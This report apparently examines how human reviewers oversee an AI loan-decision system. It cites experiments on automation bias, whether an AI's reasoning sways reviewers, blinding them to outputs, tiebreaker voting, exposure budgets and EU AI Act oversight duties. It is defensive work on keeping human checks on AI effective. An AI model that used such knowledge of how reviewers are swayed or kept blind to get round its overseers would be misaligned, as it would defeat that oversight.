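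This reply doesn't fully settle the dispute. Nobody told the pathologists which figures were bad, and a sensible person who can't tell will give some weight to all of them. Rastogi and colleagues' longer time limits don't settle it either. Collins notes that people may have been adjusting away from an anchor or deferring to the AI until they found a clear reason not to. Both would produce more disagreement over time.

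For an overseer, the name matters less than the result, because the reviewer's job is to check the output. If the bank's system is right on 90% of applications, a reviewer who makes perfect use of its output will overturn a decision only when more than 90% sure that it is wrong. The reviewer will therefore let through every error they were only 60%, 70% or 80% sure about. Collins's objection is a good reason not to call people irrational, but it isn't a reason for the bank to show them the output.

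### What reasoning adds to a recommendation

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's reasoning affects real decisions. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Some worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale.

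The best-known figure from this experiment is that "screeners with AI" were 19% more likely to align with the AI's recommendations. It appears to compare everyone who had the AI, with or without a rationale, with people who worked alone. People who worked alone never saw the recommendations, but the researchers could still count how often their decisions matched them. The 19% therefore mostly measures the effect of seeing a recommendation, and quoting it as the effect of reasoning would be a mistake.

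*The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares recommendations with and without a rationale. Proposals could fail on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the application, or on subjective ones, which called for personal judgment. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed recommendations on the objective criteria, but on the subjective criteria they followed them 12 percentage points more often. The pattern was the same among experts and non-experts.

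The researchers also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a written rationale. People who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more, so this doesn't prove that close reading led them to overrule the AI. But it fits the idea that reasons are useful when they contain a claim that someone can check.

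Following the AI more often did not lead to better decisions. Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the group with rationales did no better than the group with bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a later version found that bare recommendations improved decision quality but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made people especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even for some proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. A reviewer at the bank would make the equivalent mistake by letting a wrongful refusal stand because the system had explained it well.

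### When the overseer knows something the system does not

A reviewer is most useful when they have information that the system lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people use such information less. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for every correct answer.

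For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of "personality fit", which mattered most of the three. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw a short piece of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to it.

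| Reasoning shown | Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information | Final decisions that agreed with the AI, extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants had extra information, those who saw no reasoning disagreed with the AI on 22.7% of candidates, while those who saw reasoning disagreed on between 18% and 19%. Participants had recorded their own decisions before seeing the reasoning, so it affected how readily they stood by them. The length of the reasoning made no significant difference, which suggests that a bank would gain little by shortening a long explanation.

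Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning makes people rely less on their own knowledge. The last column of the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the next 20. On the first 20, the AI was usually the better judge, and people who saw its reasoning did slightly better because they followed the AI more. That left them less room to improve. The agreement rates are more convincing, because people who saw the reasoning deferred more to a system they knew was missing an important fact.

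### When explanations help people catch errors

Seeing an AI's reasoning doesn't always make people more compliant. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to follow, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

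Vasconcelos attributes the result to effort. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, she discussed an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage either by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

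The content of the explanation matters too. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model supplied sources. In the hiring experiment, each line of reasoning led to the same recommendation, so participants had few such warning signs.

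Whether reviewers can check the system's reasons may explain much of the disagreement between studies. A reviewer can check "Declined because the file contains no proof of income" in seconds, and will find an error if the payslip is in the file. "Declined because the overall financial profile is weak" gives the reviewer nothing to check but still makes the refusal sound considered. Evaluators at MIT Solve followed recommendations more often when they came with reasons of the second kind than when they came with no reasons, but reasons of the first kind made no such difference.

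Research in medicine hasn't produced a simple answer either. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with AI help. The study found that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, with creative tasks as the main exception. Showing people explanations did not significantly change this result. Because the result is an average over many tasks, some explanations may have helped and others hurt, but it gives a bank no reason to expect that showing reviewers the system's reasons will make them better at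 catching errors. Most of these experiments measured the accuracy of the final decision, not the share of the AI's errors that people caught.

### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

The bank could have the system point out relevant evidence without recommending a decision. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this arrangement with bare and explained recommendations, using word puzzles. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present among 16 words, which included misleading words that seemed to fit. Four of the five groups had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. After exclusions, 290 people remained in the analysis.

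To look beyond accuracy, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why people give different answers. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart. The *threshold* is how much evidence they need before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate *H*, the share of true cases to which the person says yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of other cases to which they say yes:

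sensitivity *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), threshold *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *Z*(50%) = 0 and *Z*(84%) is about 1. For example, two loan reviewers say yes when they think an application should be declined. The first declines 80% of bad applications and 20% of good ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a threshold of 0. The second declines 90% of bad applications and 34% of good ones, which gives the same sensitivity of about 1.7 but a threshold of −0.43. If half of the applications are bad, the first reviewer is right 80% of the time and the second 78%, so their accuracy looks almost the same even though the second declines many more good applicants.

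Benk and Miller found no significant differences between the groups in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but the thresholds did differ. The table shows how each kind of help changed the threshold compared with working alone.

| What participants saw | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
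| Evidence and uncertainty, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The researchers report no direct test of whether that shift was larger than the one from a recommendation alone. In both recommendation groups, the threshold for saying a theme was present also fell further between the practice trials and the test, but it did not among people who worked alone or saw only evidence.

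If half the puzzles had themes, lowering the threshold somewhat would have been an improvement, because people working alone were very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16. Even the largest shift left people more inclined to say no than yes. The result matters for blinding because the display changed people's standard of evidence in a way that didn't show in their accuracy. People who knew more about such puzzles had better sensitivity, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

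Participants took longer when they saw only the evidence, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. The system also still selects which evidence to show. If the lending system highlights an applicant's two missed payments but not five years of steady income, the reviewer can easily guess its decision. To keep the reviewer blind, the display would have to present facts on both sides, or the same set of facts for every applicant.

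### What the reviewer loses without the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning removes one way of finding errors. If the system read a monthly income as a yearly one, or confused two applicants with the same name, a sentence of reasoning can reveal the mistake at once, while the word "decline" looks the same with or without the mistake. Reasoning can also reveal a forbidden ground, such as an applicant's nationality, behind a decision that seems reasonable on the facts, but only if the reasoning is accurate.

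Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer's ability to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognize when action is needed and having the power to take it. They suggest that explanations and information about a system's uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight.

Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how often the reasoning gives an error away. Suppose that without reasoning the reviewer catches 60% of the system's errors. With reasoning, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors that it exposes but only 50% of the rest, because a plausible explanation makes those harder to doubt. If the reasoning exposes a share *v* of all errors, showing it is better when

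0.9*v* + 0.5(1 − *v*) > 0.6,

which is true when *v* is greater than 25%. These rates are invented, but a bank could estimate its own by planting known errors in old applications and giving them to reviewers with and without the reasoning. It would need to plant the kinds of errors that its system really makes. A test full of misread payslips would make reasoning look more useful than it is for a system whose usual fault is undervaluing irregular income.

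The bank can also give the reasoning to the separate auditor suggested earlier, who could check it in a sample of decisions for misread documents and forbidden grounds. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate people who check single outputs as they arrive from people who study the system's behavior over longer periods. An auditor adds to the cost, and will usually find an error only after the applicant has received the decision.

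### What European law requires overseers to understand

The law may limit how much of a system's reasoning a bank can withhold from overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud-flagging system probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

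Article 14 requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an output. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

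The requirement about automation bias gives some support to blinding, but the requirements about understanding and interpretation limit it. The list doesn't require overseers to see the reasoning for each output before judging the case. A bank could plausibly comply by training reviewers in what the system can and can't do, telling them how often it errs and on which kinds of applicants, and letting them consult the reasoning after they record a judgment. Keeping reviewers from learning anything about the system would be much harder to defend. This is an interpretation of the text, and a bank would need legal advice before relying on it.

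Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to systems such as credit scoring from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Since legislators have already moved the date once, a bank should check the Act's current text when it plans its oversight.

### How much protection the bank gets

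If the bank hides the reasoning but still shows "decline" before the reviewer has judged the application, it probably removes the smaller influence. In the experiment with students' records, a bare label lowered people's accuracy by 24 percentage points on cases where the AI was wrong and unsure. In the hiring experiment, adding reasoning to the recommendation raised agreement with the AI by about four points more than the recommendation alone. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the 12-point effect at MIT Solve shows that reasoning can matter more when the criteria are subjective. Still, a bank willing to hide only one thing would do better to hide the output until the reviewer has decided.

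Withholding the reasoning keeps the reviewer from dropping a justified objection because of a fluent argument. This protection is most useful on borderline applications, where the decision depends on overall judgment and the reviewer can't quickly test the system's claims, and least useful where the reasoning consists of facts the reviewer can look up. The bank could therefore give the reviewer checkable facts, such as the income figure the system used or the documents it failed to find, and leave out the argument that connects them to the decision.

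Withholding the reasoning does not stop the reviewer from learning the system's policy or absorbing it. In the experiments described earlier, outputs alone were enough for both.

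## Choosing when and how often overseers see outputs

If the bank hides the output until the reviewer has decided, it can then show the output and let the reviewer reconsider, send disagreements to a second person, or keep all outputs hidden from reviewers. The table lists the options from least to most separation between reviewer and system.

| Workflow | How the output can affect the decision | What the reviewer learns about the policy |
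|---|---|---|
| Output first | It can sway the reviewer from the start | One output per application |
| Own judgment first, then the output | It can change the final decision but not the first one | One output per application |
| Independent judgments with a tiebreaker | It counts as a vote, but no reviewer sees it | Little, if the bank also hides which applications went to a tiebreaker |
| No access to outputs | Not at all, unless the reviewer can guess it | Nothing from the outputs themselves |

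In the last workflow, an auditor compares the reviewers' decisions with the system's, and the reviewers never learn the results.

### Judging first, then seeing the output

The first two workflows show reviewers the same number of outputs, so judging first can protect only against anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) compared the two among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this immediately, and eight saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis.

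Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing them. The difference was statistically significant by the study's lenient standard but would not have been by the usual one.

Findings near the 60% cutoff show anchoring more clearly. Among radiologists who saw the AI's information immediately, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% when the AI's confidence was just below the cutoff to 48% when it was just above. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%. Both groups looked at the same X-rays, so the flag probably caused the larger increase in the first group.

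The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, which was 5% of those that had initially differed from the AI's. Judging first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Their independence helped them avoid only slightly more of the AI's errors. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, those who judged first did slightly worse (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance.

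Radiologists who judged cases before seeing the AI's output were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. At the bank, if a reviewer disagrees with the system and keeps their own verdict without telling anyone, a possible fault goes unreported. The software should therefore log every disagreement automatically.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect among 199 non-experts. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

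When the AI was wrong, people who worked alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% for those who used one of the three designs. The designs recovered a little under half of the loss. The 27% combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no separate figure for judging first.

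Overall accuracy was almost the same with the three designs as with immediate suggestions, because the AI was usually right. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that chose the workflow its reviewers preferred could easily end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recording a judgment before seeing the output protects that judgment, but not the work a reviewer does afterward. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people gave their own view and then tried to check a language model's answer. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the model answered 75% of them correctly.

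In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They stated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with the model, and then gave a final probability. Before the discussion, half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers. Participants started at 55% accuracy and finished at 69% without the arguments and 73% with them. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer.

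The arguments did make people significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests. They note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when language models acted as the judges. A bank could try this by having the system present the best case for approving and the best case for declining, without revealing its own decision.

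The model's behavior makes some of the successes hard to interpret. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so participants could have succeeded by believing it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

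The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They recorded a probability, read the model's written answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions the model had suggested for checking its answer. The list did not help, as people with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it.

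After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, quotes one participant who decided the AI must be right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

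Some of this increase could be reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 40% of the model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing wrong should end up about 83% confident. But people should also reject the wrong answers that the research exposes, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 50%. Participants' confidence rose instead. They seem to have treated a failed search as stronger evidence than it was, or to have interpreted what they found in the model's favor.

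Reviewers should do their own checks, such as phoning an applicant's employer or comparing payslips, before they see the AI's output. Otherwise, they may end up looking for reasons to agree with it.

Recchia and colleagues also raise the concern that, in all four workflows, an overseer who believes they know what a model would answer may lean toward that answer without seeing it. They do not claim to have shown this, and they call for experiments to test it. If they are right, judging before seeing the output will protect reviewers less and less as reviewers learn to predict the system.

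### Independent judgments with a tiebreaker

The bank can also count the system's output as a vote without showing it to the reviewer. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this method with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. They used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, then worked out what the method would have decided.

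The method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. A second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Explaining the advice did not usually close the gap. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, covering another 50,390 decisions, the independent method was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so their independent judgments were of little use.

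If everyone's errors are unrelated, the accuracy of the method is

*p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ₕ + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*p*ₕ,

where *p*ₕ is the accuracy of each person and *p*ₐ that of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the person. In the third, the AI is right, the first person is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the AI.

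Suppose the bank's reviewers are right on 80% of applications and its system on 90%. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, which is better than either alone. The first reviewer and the system disagree on 26% of applications, so the bank needs an average of 1.26 human judgments per application.

If the reviewers always copied the system, the accuracy would be 0.9, the same as the system alone.

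Between these extremes, the benefit depends on how closely people's decisions track the AI's. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the method with a majority vote of three people. In six real datasets, the method was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the paper's mathematical analysis showed that the method can't beat both the majority vote and the AI alone when people's decisions are strongly correlated with the AI's and with one another's. Reviewers who have absorbed the AI's policy would create this problem even if they don't see its output for the case they are judging.

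### Why the tiebreaker method lets through more of the AI's errors

The independent method was more accurate overall but less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the second result matters more to an overseer. In those cases, the method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice, and about 17 points less often than people working alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the method beat advice by about 10 points.

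This is partly because the first reviewer and the tiebreaker must both be right to outvote the system when it is wrong. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, they correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the system's errors. A single reviewer with the final say would correct 80%.

Tiebreakers also did badly when the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, rejecting the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The formula assumes that a tiebreaker is as accurate on these cases as on any others. But the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a second person can easily make the same mistake.

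People who received advice resisted wrong answers much better. When they had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. But they were stubborn in general, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. These rates give a *d*′ (the measure of sensitivity from the word-puzzle experiment) of about 0.4, so people could barely tell good advice from bad.

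The advised group also had some protection from anchoring, because in six of the ten datasets they had judged the same cases without AI before seeing its advice. Much of the comparison is therefore between independent voting and a form of judging first, and the 80% figure is consistent with the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise. People who see the output from the start may resist its errors less.

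The bank's choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Among 1,000 applications, suppose the system gets 100 wrong and everyone's errors are unrelated:

| Who has the final say | System errors corrected | Correct system decisions wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One blinded reviewer | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Reviewer, system and tiebreaker | 64 of 100 | 36 of 900 |

The tiebreaker prevents 144 wrong reversals but lets 16 more of the system's errors through. The single reviewer is better only if missing a system error does more than nine times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct decision. That could be true if catching the error would reveal a fault that affects thousands of other applicants.

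The bank can avoid some of this trade-off by deciding the application separately from checking the system. The tiebreaker can settle the application, while an auditor examines a sample of the cases where the tiebreaker overruled the first reviewer's objection, so that the objection still counts as evidence about the system.

The method's performance also depends on the tiebreaker's skill. Berger and colleagues divided participants into low, middle and high performers in the studies where the same people worked with and without AI. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the method beat advice by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points when the first person was also a high performer. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it was between 1 and 3.3 points worse than advice. A bank with one excellent reviewer should probably use that person to settle disagreements.

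Berger and colleagues recombined old decisions, so none of their tiebreakers knew they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker who sees that the system recommended declining an application and a colleague recommended approving it may defer to either. To reproduce the tested conditions, the bank would have to give the tiebreaker only the application. It could also mix in applications on which the reviewer and the system agreed, so that the tiebreaker can't assume every case is disputed.

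### Controlling the order of evidence in forensic science

Forensic scientists have dealt with a similar problem for years. Examiners who know what a suspect's print looks like can start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official review criticized the role of circular reasoning in the error, and at least partly for that reason the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear method of comparison.

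The remedy is *linear sequential unmasking*, in which the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners can still change their analysis afterwards, but the procedure limits which changes they may make, and they should document each one.

An expanded version applies to any kind of expert evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before looking at a sample of the suspect's writing.

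At the bank, the reviewer would start with payslips and account records, then read the loan officer's notes, and see the system's output last, if at all. The software would lock the reviewer's first verdict and ask for a written reason for any change. The saved verdicts would show how often the output changed the reviewer's decision, and in which direction.

Good evidence shows that this kind of information influences experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The paper's own experiment, which is closer to AI oversight, had participants compare faces in simulated searches. The similarity scores attached to the faces swayed their judgments even though the researchers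 had assigned the scores at random.

Changing the order in which people see information doesn't always help. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* examined how people classify deaths from a single gunshot wound, for example as suicide or homicide. Whichever they saw first, participants relied more on the story surrounding the death than on the autopsy, and they changed autopsy-based conclusions to fit the story. The researchers suggest that order matters little when the autopsy provides little evidence about the manner of death. A loan application with hardly any documents might have the same problem, because a reviewer will readily give up a weak first opinion.

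Sequencing can also be hard in practice. *Decision-making at the crime scene* concludes that it remains unclear how investigators could use the expanded method at a crime scene. Sequencing is easier at a bank, where software controls what appears on the screen, but colleagues can still mention the system's decision.

### AI as a separate reader in cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is a working example of separate judgments, because many programs already have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists from a group of ten read each mammogram independently, without seeing the AI's results. If either found something suspicious or the AI gave a risk score of 10, the case went to a consensus meeting of both readers and a program director. The radiologists could see the AI's results at the meeting.

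In this arrangement, the AI could send extra cases to the meeting but could not keep out a case that a radiologist had found suspicious. This avoids the main weakness of the tiebreaker method, in which a wrong vote from the AI can help defeat a correct human objection. A bank could similarly let its system refer applications for a second look but never overrule a reviewer. But the protection ends at the meeting, where people could be swayed by the AI's score and learn from it how the AI behaves on difficult cases.

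Replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI saves more work. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this with 275,900 past cases from two countries. Disagreements that needed another decision rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%, but the total human workload still fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. The cancer detection rate was no worse than with two human readers, within a preset margin.

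That result depends on the AI and the remaining radiologist missing different cancers. If both miss the same one, they agree, and nobody looks again. A simulation built from past readings also can't show what would happen after radiologists had worked alongside the AI for several years.

### What repeated feedback teaches

If overseers judge each case before seeing the AI's output for it, that output can't influence their judgment of that case. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "silent deployment" of a chatbot at Singapore General Hospital that worked this way. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their usual decisions about patients awaiting surgery. They could put the question to the chatbot only after finalizing a decision, and then say whether its answer matched.

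The chatbot could not influence those decisions, but the staff learned something about how it responds from every answer they saw. The study covered 80 questions, or about eight per person, so they probably didn't learn much. If they had each handled 50 cases a day this way, each would have seen 80 answers before the end of the second day. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's first answers drifted toward the AI's bias within 300 trials, even though they always gave them before seeing the AI's answer.

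A bank that wants reviewers to keep judging first can slow this down in several ways. The simplest is to show the output on only some applications. If a reviewer judges 50 applications a day and sees the output on a random tenth of them, seeing the 97 outputs that were always enough to work out a two-fact rule takes about 20 working days instead of two. The other applications also give the reviewer regular practice without AI. But practice alone isn't a remedy. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who had first practiced without AI followed its errors just as often once they had it.

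*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to have people judge some cases without AI. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, AI predictions did not improve the average quality of diagnoses, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The researchers calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Dividing cases this way would reduce people's exposure to the AI's outputs, but it suits diagnosis better than oversight, because nobody would check the cases that went to the AI alone.

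Delaying the feedback probably helps less than it seems to. If the bank waits until the end of the month and then shows each application next to its output, the reviewer gets the same evidence as with immediate feedback. Seeing hundreds of examples together may even make a pattern easier to find. A delay helps only if the reviewer has forgotten the applications and can't look them up.

Pooled feedback removes much more information. The bank could tell a reviewer, "You and the system agreed on 85 of your last 100 applications." A count from 0 to 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, while 100 separate outputs can carry up to 100 bits. Reliably identifying one of the 760 two-fact rules takes at least 9.6 bits, so a single total isn't enough. Separate totals for each income band or postal code would reveal more, as would a new total every day.

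A total doesn't tell reviewers which of their decisions were wrong, so they can't learn much from it. To train them, the bank could instead show them which approved loans customers repaid, or have an experienced lender comment on their decisions. This feedback teaches reviewers about lending and reveals the system's policy only to the extent that the policy matches good lending.

Dividing applications among more reviewers reduces how many outputs each one sees. If the bank divides them randomly, each reviewer still sees a small sample of the whole policy. If it divides them by type, a reviewer who handles only car loans may learn the rule for car loans quickly but nothing about mortgages. Either way, the protection depends on reviewers not telling each other what they have seen.

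Rotation limits each reviewer's total exposure by moving them to other work before they learn too much about the AI's decision policy. However, the bank loses experienced reviewers and has to train new ones. Nobody seems to know how long a reviewer must stay away before they are effectively blind again.

Medical studies often include a break so that readers forget particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks before showing a radiologist the same patient again, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* left six weeks between readings done without AI and those done with it. In that time, a reviewer may forget an applicant but still remember that the system counts short employment histories against people, so these breaks are not evidence that a six-week rotation would keep reviewers blind to the system's policy.

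Reviewers can also infer outputs from the workflow without being shown them. If the only possible outputs are "approve" and "decline", reviewers who find out which of their decisions went to a tiebreaker can work out every output, because the system disagreed with them on those applications and agreed on the rest. The bank therefore has to hide referrals from first reviewers, along with final decisions that differ from theirs.

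### Working out an exposure budget

An exposure budget limits how many outputs each reviewer may see. Suppose the bank receives 12,000 applications a year and six reviewers judge 2,000 each. Before introducing the system, the bank shows its outputs to 20 people who know lending but won't work as reviewers. After every ten outputs, it tests whether they can predict new ones better than people who have seen none. The fastest learner succeeds after seeing 60.

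Twenty testers have about an 88% chance of including someone from the fastest tenth of learners (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). One of the six reviewers could still be faster than every tester, so the bank halves the figure and allows each reviewer 30 outputs.

A reviewer who judges 2,000 applications a year judges about eight per working day, so seeing the output after every judgment would use up this budget in about four days. Showing the output only when the reviewer and the system disagree would also exceed the budget. If the system is right on 90% of applications and the reviewer on 94%, with unrelated errors, they disagree on about 15%, or 296 applications per reviewer in a year, nearly ten times the budget.

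The bank therefore shows first reviewers no outputs during normal work and sends disagreements to tiebreakers, who also see none. Each reviewer sees two outputs a month in a training meeting, which uses 24 of the 30 in the first year. The remaining six are for customer complaints in which the reviewer must know what the system decided.

The budget should not renew automatically in January, since there is no evidence that reviewers forget a policy over a year. A new version of the system doesn't necessarily justify a fresh budget, because it may make the same decisions as the old one on most applications. The bank can test reviewers again before showing them more outputs, or choose other people for the training meetings.

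The limit of 30 may also be too high, because the test behind it measured when people could *predict* the system, and they may start to adopt its errors earlier. There is little direct evidence on whether delayed feedback, rotation or a fixed budget keeps overseers independent over months of real work. The case for these measures is based mainly on the finding that people learn from the outputs they see.

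## Testing whether the blinding held

A bank that hides or rations outputs still has to check whether its reviewers have stayed blind. Clinical trials face the same problem. A trial may give half its patients a placebo and tell nobody who got which pill, but a side effect or a careless nurse can reveal it. Researchers check by asking people to guess which pill was given, and a bank can adapt this method.

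### Counting right and wrong guesses

Patients usually choose between three answers: the real treatment, the dummy, or "don't know". In 2004 Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index that turns the answers from one group into a single number:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses)/all answers.

The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. A "don't know" counts toward the total but as neither right nor wrong, so it pulls the index toward zero.

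For example, *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* reports the guesses of 11 patients who had received a new combination of treatments. Six guessed correctly, three thought they had received the control treatment and two didn't know, which gives (6 − 3)/11 = 0.27. An approximate 95% interval for an index *b* is

*b* ± 1.96√((*c* + *w* − *b*²)/*n*),

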